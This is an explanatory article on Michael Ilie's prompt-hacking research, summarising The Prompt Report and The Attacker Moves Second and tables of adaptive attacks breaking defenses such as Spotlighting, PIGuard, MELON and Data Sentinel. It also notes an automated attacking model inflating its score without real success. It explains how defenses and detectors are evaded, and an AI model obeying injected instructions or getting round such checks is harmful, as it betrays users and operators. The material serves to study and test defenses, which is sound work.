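# Michael Ilie on prompt hacking and the testing of language model defenses

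## Michael Ilie's work and The Prompt Report

Michael Ilie researches prompt hacking, which means attacking a language model by manipulating its input text. A language model is a program that responds to text with more text, and a prompt is the input that guides the response. Companies build chatbots, search tools and personal assistants on such models. Because the models take instructions in ordinary language, anyone who can add text to a model's input, including an attacker, can try to instruct it.

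His published work on the subject consists mainly of two papers with many co-authors. In *The Prompt Report* (2024), Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues catalogued techniques for writing prompts and gave part of one chapter to attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers test defenses against attacks that are too weak. A defense here is any prompt, training method, filter or system design meant to stop prompt hacking.

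### Roles and credited work

Ilie's affiliation on the 2024 survey was the University of Maryland. An undated university news story, *UMD Researchers Lead a Comprehensive Survey on Prompting Techniques*, describes him and the survey's lead author, Sander Schulhoff, as undergraduates majoring in computer science. By 2025 his affiliation was HackAPrompt. The listing for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, where Nasr and colleagues published the later paper, gives his affiliation as Learn Prompting.

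Learn Prompting and HackAPrompt are sister organizations, and Schulhoff is chief executive of both. Learn Prompting began as a guide to prompts that Schulhoff wrote for a college English class and put online in October 2022, and it now also sells courses. HackAPrompt began as a prompt hacking competition and became a platform for red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Its page on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, lists Ilie as one of four team members. Learn Prompting has a commercial interest in the 2025 paper, which it uses to advertise the red-teaming course and certificate it sells. But twelve of the paper's fourteen authors work elsewhere, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

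Both papers end with a statement of who did what. Ilie was co-lead author of the survey. He managed the codebase, ran experiments, collected data and helped with several sections, including a case study in prompt writing. Sevien Schulhoff led the work on security, with contributions from Konstantine Kahadze.

For the 2025 paper, Ilie, Sander Schulhoff and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich proposed having people attack the defenses by hand, alongside the automated attacks that other authors were building. Ilie and Schulhoff then organized the human attacks as an online competition with more than 500 participants. Nasr, Carlini and Tramèr wrote the first draft, and all the authors edited the text and shaped its final framing. The competition is therefore the part of the paper's argument most safely connected with Ilie.

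Few statements from Ilie himself are available. He told the university that the survey standardizes methods and terms, "making it easier for anyone to understand and apply these techniques", and that the team released its code so that others could check and reproduce the work. He seems to have given no public talk or interview about defenses, so the positions described below are those of groups of authors.

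### What counts as prompt hacking

Schulhoff and colleagues use the term "prompt hacking" for any attack that works by manipulating the prompt. They took the term from *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), an earlier paper on the first HackAPrompt competition, and use it to cover two kinds of attack.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. One example is a wording that makes a chatbot write a threat when its developer trained it not to. A prompt injection is an input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application, and indirect when the attacker leaves it in material the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass + AIRTP+ Certification* uses the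 phrase "instructions hidden in outside content" for the indirect kind.

These definitions are broad enough to cover both of Ilie's papers, but the two papers distinguish jailbreak from injection differently.

The Prompt Report (2024) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by whether the attacker has a developer's instructions to override. In its example, a developer has written a template that asks for a book recommendation, with a gap for a description of the reader, and a user fills the gap with a command. The model receives the template and the command as one piece of text and, the report argues, cannot tell the developer's instructions from the user's, which is why it calls prompt injection an architectural problem. If the user gave the same command directly to the model, without a template, the user would still be the attacker, but the report would call it a jailbreak. This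 distinction fits the competition behind the term, in which contestants typed into gaps in ten templates and tried to make the model output a set phrase or a hidden key.

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues distinguished jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intentions the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak, a user works against the model's designer, usually to obtain harmful content. In a prompt injection, a bad actor works against the user, for instance to steal private data, delete files or send emails the user never authorized.

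Some cases change category between the two schemes. Schulhoff and colleagues classify a customer talking a company's chatbot into selling a product at a very low price as prompt injection. Nobody is attacking the user, so the case falls outside the 2025 definition of injection. It also fits awkwardly as a jailbreak, because the customer is defeating the shop's instructions and not necessarily the model maker's. An email with hidden commands is a central case of injection under the 2025 definition, but the 2024 wording, which refers to "user input", hardly covers it. Anyone who compares figures for "prompt injection" across these years needs to check who the attacker and the target were.

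### Making the survey

The Prompt Report mainly surveyed prompt writing in general, a field in which, according to the report, people used the same words for different things and different words for the same thing. The survey followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for systematic literature reviews, and searched arXiv, Semantic Scholar and ACL with 44 keywords, including "jailbreak prompt" and "prompt injection".

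In the first round of sorting, human reviewers labeled 1,661 articles, checking, among other things, whether each one proposed a new prompting technique and whether it dealt with prompts made of ordinary words. They excluded papers that focused on training a model. To see how much these judgments depended on the reviewer, two annotators independently reviewed 300 of the articles. They agreed on 92%, and after correcting for chance agreement, the figure was 81%.

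The Prompt Report used a GPT-4 prompt to sort the remaining articles and compared the output with 100 human labels. Precision was 89%, so about nine in ten of the papers GPT-4 marked as relevant were relevant. Recall was 75%, so it missed about a quarter of the relevant papers. Both figures are rough because they are based on only 100 labels, but they show that the classifier was better at excluding irrelevant papers than at finding all the relevant ones. Together, the human and machine labels cut 4,247 unique records to 1,565 papers.

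The Prompt Report draws on the literature to define a vocabulary of 33 terms and sort 58 text-based prompting techniques into six groups. It also lists 40 techniques for images, audio and other media. It does not claim that the techniques work, and it advises readers not to take the literature's results at face value.

The selection rules also limit what the survey can contribute on security. They excluded papers about training, so a paper on training a model to resist attacks would not have qualified. Neither would a paper that only tested existing defenses, because it would not have introduced a new prompting technique. The pages on attacks and defenses are best read as an informed overview by people close to the subject, rather than as findings drawn from 1,565 systematically chosen papers.

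### Two experiments with prompts

Schulhoff and colleagues also ran two experiments. Both used models that are now several generations old, so the scores are only of historical interest.

The first compared six prompting techniques on gpt-3.5-turbo, using 2,800 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The simplest technique gave the model only an instruction and the question. Others added solved examples, a request to reason step by step, or both. For two of the techniques, the authors ran the same prompt three times and took the majority answer. They tried each of the other four in six versions, combining three wordings with two layouts.

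Prompts that included solved examples with written-out reasoning did best. More complex techniques generally scored higher. The one large exception was asking for step-by-step reasoning without giving any examples, which did much worse than simply asking the question. The authors said they could not explain that drop.

In the second experiment, an expert, Sander Schulhoff, took on the hard task of getting a model to recognize "entrapment" in posts from an online forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Entrapment is the feeling that there is no way out of an unbearable situation, and clinicians treat it as an important warning sign of a suicidal crisis. Two trained coders had labeled 221 posts. Schulhoff worked with 121 of them and set aside the other 100 for testing.

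He went through 47 recorded steps in about 20 hours. The first prompts scored zero because the model gave mental health advice instead of the label he needed. He fixed this by switching to another version of GPT-4. His best prompt contained ten posts with model-written reasoning about each label. It reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.53.

The Prompt Report gives conflicting figures for the precision and recall behind that F1 score. A summary near the start of the case study lists precision as 0.86 and recall as 0.38, while the step-by-step account reverses them. The step-by-step account is almost certainly right, since the prompts tried just before and after also combined high recall with low precision. F1 is the same either way, but the difference matters in practice. A recall of 0.86 means the prompt found most of the posts that expressed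 entrapment, and a precision of 0.38 means more than half of the posts it flagged were false alarms. That is the better balance for a screening tool because, as The Prompt Report notes, missing a person at risk may be worse than a false alarm.

The record of how fragile the prompts were has aged best. Schulhoff had added a professor's email explaining the project to the prompt and accidentally pasted it twice. Removing the duplicate lowered F1 by 0.07, and replacing the names in the email with other names lowered it by 0.08. Some of this may be noise, because repeat runs of the same prompt could differ by as much as 0.04 even with the randomness settings at zero. Still, The Prompt Report concedes that prompting "remains a difficult to explain black art".

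Finally, they gave the task to DSPy, a program that searches for good prompts automatically. After 16 rounds, it had produced a prompt that scored 0.548 on the 100 test posts, well above Schulhoff's prompts on the same posts, without using the email or his other hints. The Prompt Report concluded that automated search had great promise and that combining it with human revision worked best.

Both experiments bear on attacks, although neither involved an attacker. If a stray copy of an email can change a model's behavior, a developer who adds a protective sentence to a prompt cannot be sure how that sentence will work across all the inputs strangers might send. A program that searches for higher-scoring prompts can also be used to find prompts that break a defense.

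### Claims about security

The Prompt Report begins its security pages with harms. Attackers had extracted training data from models and copied the private templates behind commercial applications. Models that write code sometimes call for software packages that do not exist, and an attacker who learns which names come up often can publish malicious packages under them. The report also mentions a customer who sued an airline and won after its chatbot misinformed him or her about refunds. It suggests the precedent might also apply when someone has tricked the chatbot, which nobody had done in this case.

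They wrote that jailbreaks and prompt injections were unsolved and "likely are impossible to solve entirely". They offered no proof, but their reason, at least for prompt injection, was that a model takes in trusted and untrusted words through the same channel. Later opinion has stayed close to theirs. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organization that publishes widely used lists of software risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. In November, *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming, described a growing view that developers can contain prompt injection but will probably never eliminate it. This agreement doesn't prove that the problem is unsolvable, but two more years of work on defenses had evidently not changed specialists' minds.

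Some defenses can help even if prompt hacking is "impossible to solve entirely," and Schulhoff and colleagues ranked two of them. They ranked the defensive prompt lower. This is an added instruction telling the model not to produce anything malicious or not to obey commands in the user's text. They concluded from the first HackAPrompt competition, whose contestants wrote some 600,000 prompts, that no defensive prompt is fully secure, although such prompts reduce prompt hacking to some extent.

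The Prompt Report rates detectors as generally more helpful than defensive prompts, but it supports this with neither an experiment nor a citation. A detector is a separate tool, often a model trained on malicious prompts, that inspects an input and flags it if it looks like an attack. Developers can build it into a larger set of rules, so that a flagged message gets a canned reply. The ranking is plausible because a defensive prompt only adds text for the same model to weigh against the attacker's, while a detector makes a separate judgment. But a detector trained on known attacks may do poorly on attacks that look different, and the 2024 survey includes no test against an attacker who knows the detector is there and keeps trying.

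## Why defenses should be tested against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues posted in October 2025, describes how to test a defense against attackers who adapt to it and argues that every defense needs such a test. Many of the researchers they criticize test only against a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. Others run a general-purpose attack program with little computing power and don't adjust it to the defense. In tests like these, attacks had success rates near zero against most of the twelve defenses in the paper.

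### Why old attacks say little about new ones

Once a company deploys a filter or a researcher publishes one, an attacker can study and probe it before deciding what to send. A determined attacker will look for the best available attack, so the defender needs to know how well that attack works. Attacks written before the defense existed are poor evidence of this, because they were not designed to beat it and its makers may have used them to build it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that evaluators must use adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the particular defense.

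A defense that does well against old attacks may still fail against new ones, because attackers look for cases unlike those it was tested on. In most of machine learning, a good score on a sample does predict a good score on new cases, but only when the new cases resemble the sample.

A little notation makes the gap exact. Let $A$ be the set of all attacks that the rules of a test permit. Let $p(a)$ be the share of scenarios in which attack $a$ succeeds, where a scenario is one combination of model, defense, user task and attacker's goal. The risk is the highest success rate that any permitted attack reaches:

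$$R = \max_{a \in A} p(a)$$

A static test tries only a list $T$ taken from $A$, so it measures

$$R_T = \max_{a \in T} p(a) \le R$$

The inequality holds because every attack in $T$ is also in $A$. The test gives a lower bound on the risk but no upper bound.

Suppose a company tests an email assistant against three well-known attacks in 100 scenarios, and the attacks succeed in 0, 1 and 2 scenarios. The company reports a risk of 2%. An attacker then reads the company's description of its filter and writes a fourth attack, which succeeds in 60 scenarios. The company measured the first three attacks correctly, but the risk was at least 60% all along, and it may be higher because nobody has tried a fifth attack. An adaptive test also gives only a lower bound, but it uses attacks for which $p(a)$ is likely to be high.

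### What the attacker knows and can spend

The standard comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Nasr and colleagues adopt this assumption and distinguish three levels of access to the model:

- With white-box access, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output.
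- With black-box access that includes scores, the attacker can only send inputs, but sees the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs.
- With black-box access to text alone, the attacker sees only the model's final answers.

They also decline to cap the attacker's computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much computing power it takes to break. Under a low cap, an attack might fail only because the tester ran out of time. They accept that a system can be protected by the amount of computing an attack requires, as in encryption, where an attack would need more than current technology can deliver. A defense that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't have that protection.

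The paper uses four families of attack. Gradient methods use the model's internal parameters to estimate which changes to a text would help the attacker. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding attempts that score well. Search methods have a language model write many variants and build on the promising ones. In human red-teaming, people write the attacks. The authors argue that nobody should call a defense robust if it fails against any of these.

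They consider gradient methods still unreliable on text and used one against only a single defense. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) reached a similar view in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools for a user while reading material that may contain prompt injections. Across 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, search had a success rate of 45.2% against a small open model, compared with 24.1% for the gradient method, even though the gradient method requires more access to the model.

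### The precedent of image classifiers

Two of the authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had already seen the same thing happen in image recognition, often through their own attacks. Researchers in that field study adversarial examples, which are pictures changed so slightly that people hardly notice but a classifier mislabels them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that in 2017 Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten proposed methods of detecting such pictures.

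In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them relied on disrupting the signal that attack programs use to find harmful images. This made the images harder to find but did not eliminate them. Using attacks suited to each defense, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, under the conditions that each defense's own paper had set.

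In response, researchers began testing more of their new defenses adaptively. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), the share rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr and his co-authors circumvented all thirteen recent defenses they examined. Defense papers commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without considering what the new defense required. The word "adaptive" in a paper therefore doesn't guarantee a serious test. They also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", which now looks too strong, since attack programs built on language models do part of the tailoring.

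Some image defenses survived. One method trained the classifier on new attacks generated throughout training. The classifier kept 47% accuracy under attack, which Athalye and colleagues found consistent with the claims of the method's inventors. Researchers can therefore use a strong adaptive test to distinguish a partly effective defense from a worthless one.

The analogy with image classifiers has limits, which Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr describe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Image researchers worked with exact rules, under which an attacker could change each pixel by a small fixed amount and succeeded if the model gave a wrong label. An attacker can send a language model any text at all, and whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgment. The image research is a good reason to distrust static scores, but it doesn't provide a test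 for language models as dependable as the ones used for images.

### Graders that mislead

The inequality above assumes that testers correctly judge which attacks succeeded. If they count failed attacks as successes, the reported figure can exceed the true risk.

It is often easy to tell whether a prompt injection succeeded. AgentDojo uses ordinary code to check whether, for example, an email was sent or money was transferred. Jailbreaks are harder to score because someone must judge whether a text is harmful, and researchers usually use another model for this. Rando and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong. Many graders count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. An attack can fool the grader as well as the model, so that a real success is recorded as a failure. And a defense that blocks whatever the grader would call unsafe will automatically look perfectly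 safe.

Automated attackers make this worse because they pursue a high score, whether or not it reflects a real success. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model raised its score in a way that revealed nothing meaningful about the defense. The researchers therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

Later work has measured how bad graders can be. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several with human majority votes on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%, so the measured success rate would vary widely with the grader. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses that an automated grader had marked as harmful, and rated 5,205 of them harmless. That error rate is not typical, because some of the attacks made thousands of attempts, and each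 attempt gives the grader another chance to raise a false alarm. But on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other graders did only slightly better than chance on average. A bad grader can therefore make a jailbreak defense look either weaker or stronger than it is.

Errors can also come from the defender's side of a test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) kept the attack, prompts, defense and grader the same and changed only which text the defense could read. Depending on that choice, the defense's benefit was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none. Testing with a stronger attacker would not have exposed this error.

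### When to stop testing

A failed attack does not prove that a defense is safe. Athalye and colleagues wrote in 2018 that one working attack shows that an attacker can bypass a defense, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Nasr and colleagues accept this and write that an evaluation should "try as hard as possible to break the defense and ultimately fail". They advise academic researchers to spend time attacking their own defenses and to make it easy for others to try, but they do not say how much unsuccessful testing is enough.

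Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind experiment in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, in which groups of AI agents attacked several models in 100 scenarios. Three weaker attacking models found no successful attacks against Gemini 4 Argon in 150 queries per scenario, so a developer who had stopped there would have reported a success rate of zero. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within the full budget of 320. These figures measure the model's own resistance, not the danger to customers, because the team had switched off protections outside the model and the attackers' goals were arbitrary actions that were not necessarily harmful.

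Sometimes an attack fails because the test isn't working. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defense against indirect prompt injection, reports an attempted adaptive attack in which the attacking program received no signal it could learn from. The paper does not count this in the defense's favor, since "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

A developer can honestly claim only that a defense held against a particular attacker, for a given number of queries, in a given share of scenarios. Whether that is good enough for release depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. The developer has to test again when stronger attackers appear.

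### Is the unlimited attacker realistic?

A company selling an email assistant faces attackers with limited resources. It can limit queries, ban accounts and keep its filters secret, and it may care more about stopping many unskilled attackers than one expert. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that layered defenses might be secure enough even if they only make successful attacks unlikely. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and they leave the question of what resources strong attacks require to future research.

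Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, call the 2025 tests a valuable worst-case check, but one that others cannot reproduce or scale up because people often helped to generate the attacks. They also say the attacker in those tests had access to the model's weights, which is an overstatement, since only one of the twelve defenses faced a gradient attack. Their own attacker is far weaker. It is not told which defense it faces, receives only the success rate of its attacks, and gets six rounds of revision. Against one detector on GPT-4o-mini, it still raised the success rate from the static score of 0% to 28.0%, which showed that the static score was unreliable. The danger depended heavily on the model, however, and the rate reached only 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same detector.

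A resource-intensive search may also be worthwhile if the attacker can reuse the result. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on several tasks at once also worked on new tasks, but attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

The unlimited attacker is the right standard for a paper that claims its defense is robust, because that claim covers attackers the defense has not been tested against. It is too strict as the only test for releasing a product, because the developer also needs to know what a realistic attacker would achieve and how much it would cost.

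### Who tests this way now

Several groups have built adaptive attackers into benchmarks that others can run, such as AutoDojo. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li set attacking models against defending ones in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded in 0–1% of contests with their first message, and in 8.3–19.0% when they had 15 rounds to adapt. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss many attacks. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defenses against prompt injection, also reports that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones against nearly all the defenses it covers.

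Tests against attackers who adapt are useful for choosing between defenses because some defenses hold up. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a filter in ordinary application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Ma and colleagues found that several defenses that restrict the model's actions also held up well. One of these, ROPE, is partly their own work. The most effective, CaMeL, reduced utility (the share of ordinary tasks the system still completes) the most on four of five models.

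*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports, as a preliminary finding, that the attack success rate against a defense outside the model fell from 4.2% to 2.6% under adaptive attack. An attacker who can adapt can always reuse the old attacks, so a lower rate may mean that the adaptive attacker was weak.

Some papers on defenses test against adaptive attackers and others do not. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims". *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the defenses that had done best on static tests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) uses only attackers who know the defense, and names the one defense its budget did not allow it to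 test this way. *RAISED* (October 2026) still limits its claims to static attacks, and says so openly. These examples cannot show how common adaptive testing has become, because they are not a count like the one Tramèr and his co-authors gave for image defenses.

At least two large laboratories have adopted adaptive testing. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacking model that OpenAI trained against models that were learning to resist it. OpenAI has used this attacker or its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.2, and also uses it for evaluation. The paper cites Nasr and colleagues on the danger of training against a limited set of attacks. It shares two authors with their paper, and the Google DeepMind study shares three. The method has spread partly because the people who argued for it work at these companies. Outsiders have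 trouble checking the results because, as Kurakin and colleagues note, most groups withhold their attack code or attacking models for fear of misuse.

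## What the tests of twelve defenses found

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defenses of four kinds and attacked each one with the automated method they thought most likely to beat it. They got past every defense at least part of the time. They report a success rate "above 90% for most", which is true of most of the defenses on at least one model, but the rate varied widely between models.

### How the defenses work

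Defensive prompts change the text a model receives without changing the model. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which part to follow. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, in case the model is no longer following it. Both target prompt injection. Robust prompt optimization (RPO) targets jailbreaks. It uses a program to search for protective wording that works against a collection of earlier and newly generated attacks.

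Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Their developers produced the examples partly with simple rules and partly with automated search, and hoped the model would learn to resist other attacks too. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other two are meant to stop prompt injection.

Filters are detectors that check a model's inputs or outputs. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product.

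Data Sentinel and MELON each rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it, so the system flags the text. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request the second time with a harmless request to summarize what the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the user's request probably didn't cause it, so MELON flags an injection.

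### Results under automated attack

The authors tested eight of the twelve defenses on AgentDojo, using 80 scenarios, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. They first ran a fixed attack template that comes with the benchmark, then their search program, with up to 800 tries per scenario. The table gives the template's success rate first and the search's second. Both rates are per scenario, so a scenario counts as a success for the search if any of the tries worked.

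| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
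| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

Meta SecAlign has its own column because it is itself a model, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training against injections. Its result as a defense is therefore the top entry in that column, 96%.

The static test revealed little on GPT-5 Mini because the template never worked on that model, even with no defense. A developer who ran the test there would have reported a perfect score for any defense. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the template's success rate by only two points, so even the static test was enough to suggest that the defense was weak.

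The two figures in each cell differ in the number of attempts as well as in adaptation, because the template is one fixed text and the search could try repeatedly. But the search rarely needed many tries. When it succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 tries. The highest median for any combination of defense and model was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini.

MELON's result on Llama 3.3 also shows how much it helped to keep the defense secret. An attacker who knew nothing about the defense succeeded in 76% of scenarios, and one who knew exactly how it worked succeeded in 95%.

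For the other four defenses, the researchers used the tests from the original papers. They tested RPO and Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, using an attacking model that learned from its own attempts. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. A gradient attack on RPO succeeded 96% of the time. In the StruQ test, the attacking model had to make the defended model print a set phrase, and it succeeded in every case.

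Data Sentinel's failure is the most instructive of the four because its developers had prepared for adaptive attackers. They had trained the detector against a simulated opponent, and it caught almost all of the adaptive attacks they tried. Nasr and colleagues used their attacking model to make the target model do a different classification task from the one it was given, such as spam detection instead of sentiment analysis. The attacks evaded the detector in every case, and the target model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. The attacking model did badly at first and then improved suddenly, so a shorter test would have made Data Sentinel look strong.

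At least two of the 2025 paper's authors had promoted defenses that it criticizes. Chawin Sitawarin, who built the search program, is a co-author of the StruQ paper. Sander Schulhoff wrote the Learn Prompting page that the 2025 paper cites for Prompt Sandwiching.

### Differences between models

Excluding the top row, the table has 28 combinations of a defense and a model. The search reached 90% in 14 of them. Ten of the other 14 involve GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard or both.

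On GPT-5 Mini, some defenses clearly helped. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defense, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor. With about 80 scenarios per combination, drops that large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the small differences with Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and Protect AI could easily be. The paper's claim that defensive prompts "offer no robustness improvement beyond the undefended model" fits Gemini 2.5 Pro but is wrong for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini.

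The authors believe that a larger budget would also produce high success rates against GPT-5 Mini, but they did not try one. This is plausible, because Google DeepMind's agent swarms kept finding new successes as they made more queries. However, running the same search for longer might not be enough, since it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries. The authors suggest running several searches in parallel.

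The last column gives some evidence on layered defenses, since each filter there protects a model already trained to resist injections. PIGuard lowered the search's success rate on Meta SecAlign from 96% to 64%, and Model Armor lowered it to 82%. Even with these reductions, an attacker who can make a few hundred attempts has a better than even chance of success.

### What the defenses cost in utility

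PIGuard was the hardest of the filters to beat, but it was also one of those that reduced utility most. Gemini 2.5 Pro's utility on the full AgentDojo benchmark fell from 74% to 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI, to 58% with MELON and to 59% with Model Armor. False alarms are the likely reason, because a filter that flags an ordinary email as an attack stops the agent from finishing its job.

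Nasr and colleagues write that all the filters substantially harmed utility, but their own figures for PromptGuard contradict this. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 72% utility with it, and GPT-5 Mini scored slightly higher than with no defense. PromptGuard also stopped very few attacks, so it probably flagged few inputs of any kind.

Making a filter stricter can block more attacks, but it will also block more legitimate material. The authors therefore doubt that the filters that gave modest protection would still do so if they were tuned to keep false alarms at an acceptable level.

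Defensive prompts generally reduced utility less. Gemini 2.5 Pro's utility changed by no more than about a point with either prompt, although Spotlighting cut Llama 3.3's from 57% to 39%. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard lowered the search's success rate by about the same amount, but Spotlighting did not reduce utility, while PIGuard cut it from 72% to 54%. The Prompt Report's general preference for detectors over defensive prompts does not hold for that model.

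### Why the results do not make a ranking

The authors warn against ranking the defenses by these twelve results, which measure different things. A 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers means that a model produced harmful text. Against StruQ, it means that a model printed a harmless phrase, and against MELON, it would mean that an agent carried out an action for the attacker. Data Sentinel's 80% is the accuracy of a hijacked classifier, not an attack success rate.

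Comparisons within the AgentDojo table are safer because the scenarios and the search program were the same, but the attacker's information differed. Against filters, the search received the detector's confidence score and verdict, which a real attacker would seldom see. For Protect AI, the authors also dropped some of the attacker's goals because the filter deleted the secret the attacker wanted. Every figure is also a lower bound on the risk, so PIGuard's 71% may mean that PIGuard is stronger than the other filters, or that this search was poorly suited to attacking it.

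### Designs that fix the plan first

The twelve defenses do not include CaMeL, IPIGuard or Tool Filter, which set an agent's steps before it reads any untrusted material. If a user asks for a summary of an email, for example, the plan is to open the email and summarize it, and nothing in the email can add a step that sends money.

Nasr and colleagues left these designs out because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios they selected. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce utility, though they give no figure. For example, if the user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the agent cannot plan its steps without reading the email. Ma and colleagues measured a large loss of utility for CaMeL, which is consistent with this.

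Five of the paper's fourteen authors, including Carlini and Tramèr, also co-wrote the paper that introduced CaMeL. Leaving CaMeL out meant that their own design didn't face a hard test, but testing it on these scenarios would have made it look better than it is. They propose a fairer test, limited to scenarios in which the agent's steps have to depend on what it reads. Until someone runs such a test, the 2025 results are evidence against defenses that let a model choose its actions after reading an attacker's text, but provide little evidence about designs that remove that choice.

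### Newer models in 2026

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since published adaptive tests of newer ones. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September. The card, a report on how Anthropic tested the model, includes both static and adaptive tests. It cites the 2025 paper in warning against relying on static benchmarks.

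On a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 overall and 0.3% in coding scenarios. Anthropic also used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had trained against earlier Claude models on 40 other coding scenarios. Shade then had 200 attempts at each of those 40 scenarios against the new models. The next table gives the results for the latest version of Shade. "Probes" are an added safeguard that inspects what an agent's tools return and flags likely injections. All four models used extended reasoning.

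| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

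The probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts against Fable 5.1 that would otherwise have succeeded, but an attacker with 200 attempts still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios. The more attempts a real attacker gets, the more the second figure matters. Anthropic argues that the test deliberately favors the attacker, because real attackers don't know the target's setup and risk detection each time they try. An older version of Shade succeeded in only 9.3% of attempts against Fable 5.1 on the same scenarios, so the result of such a test depends heavily on the quality of the attacker.

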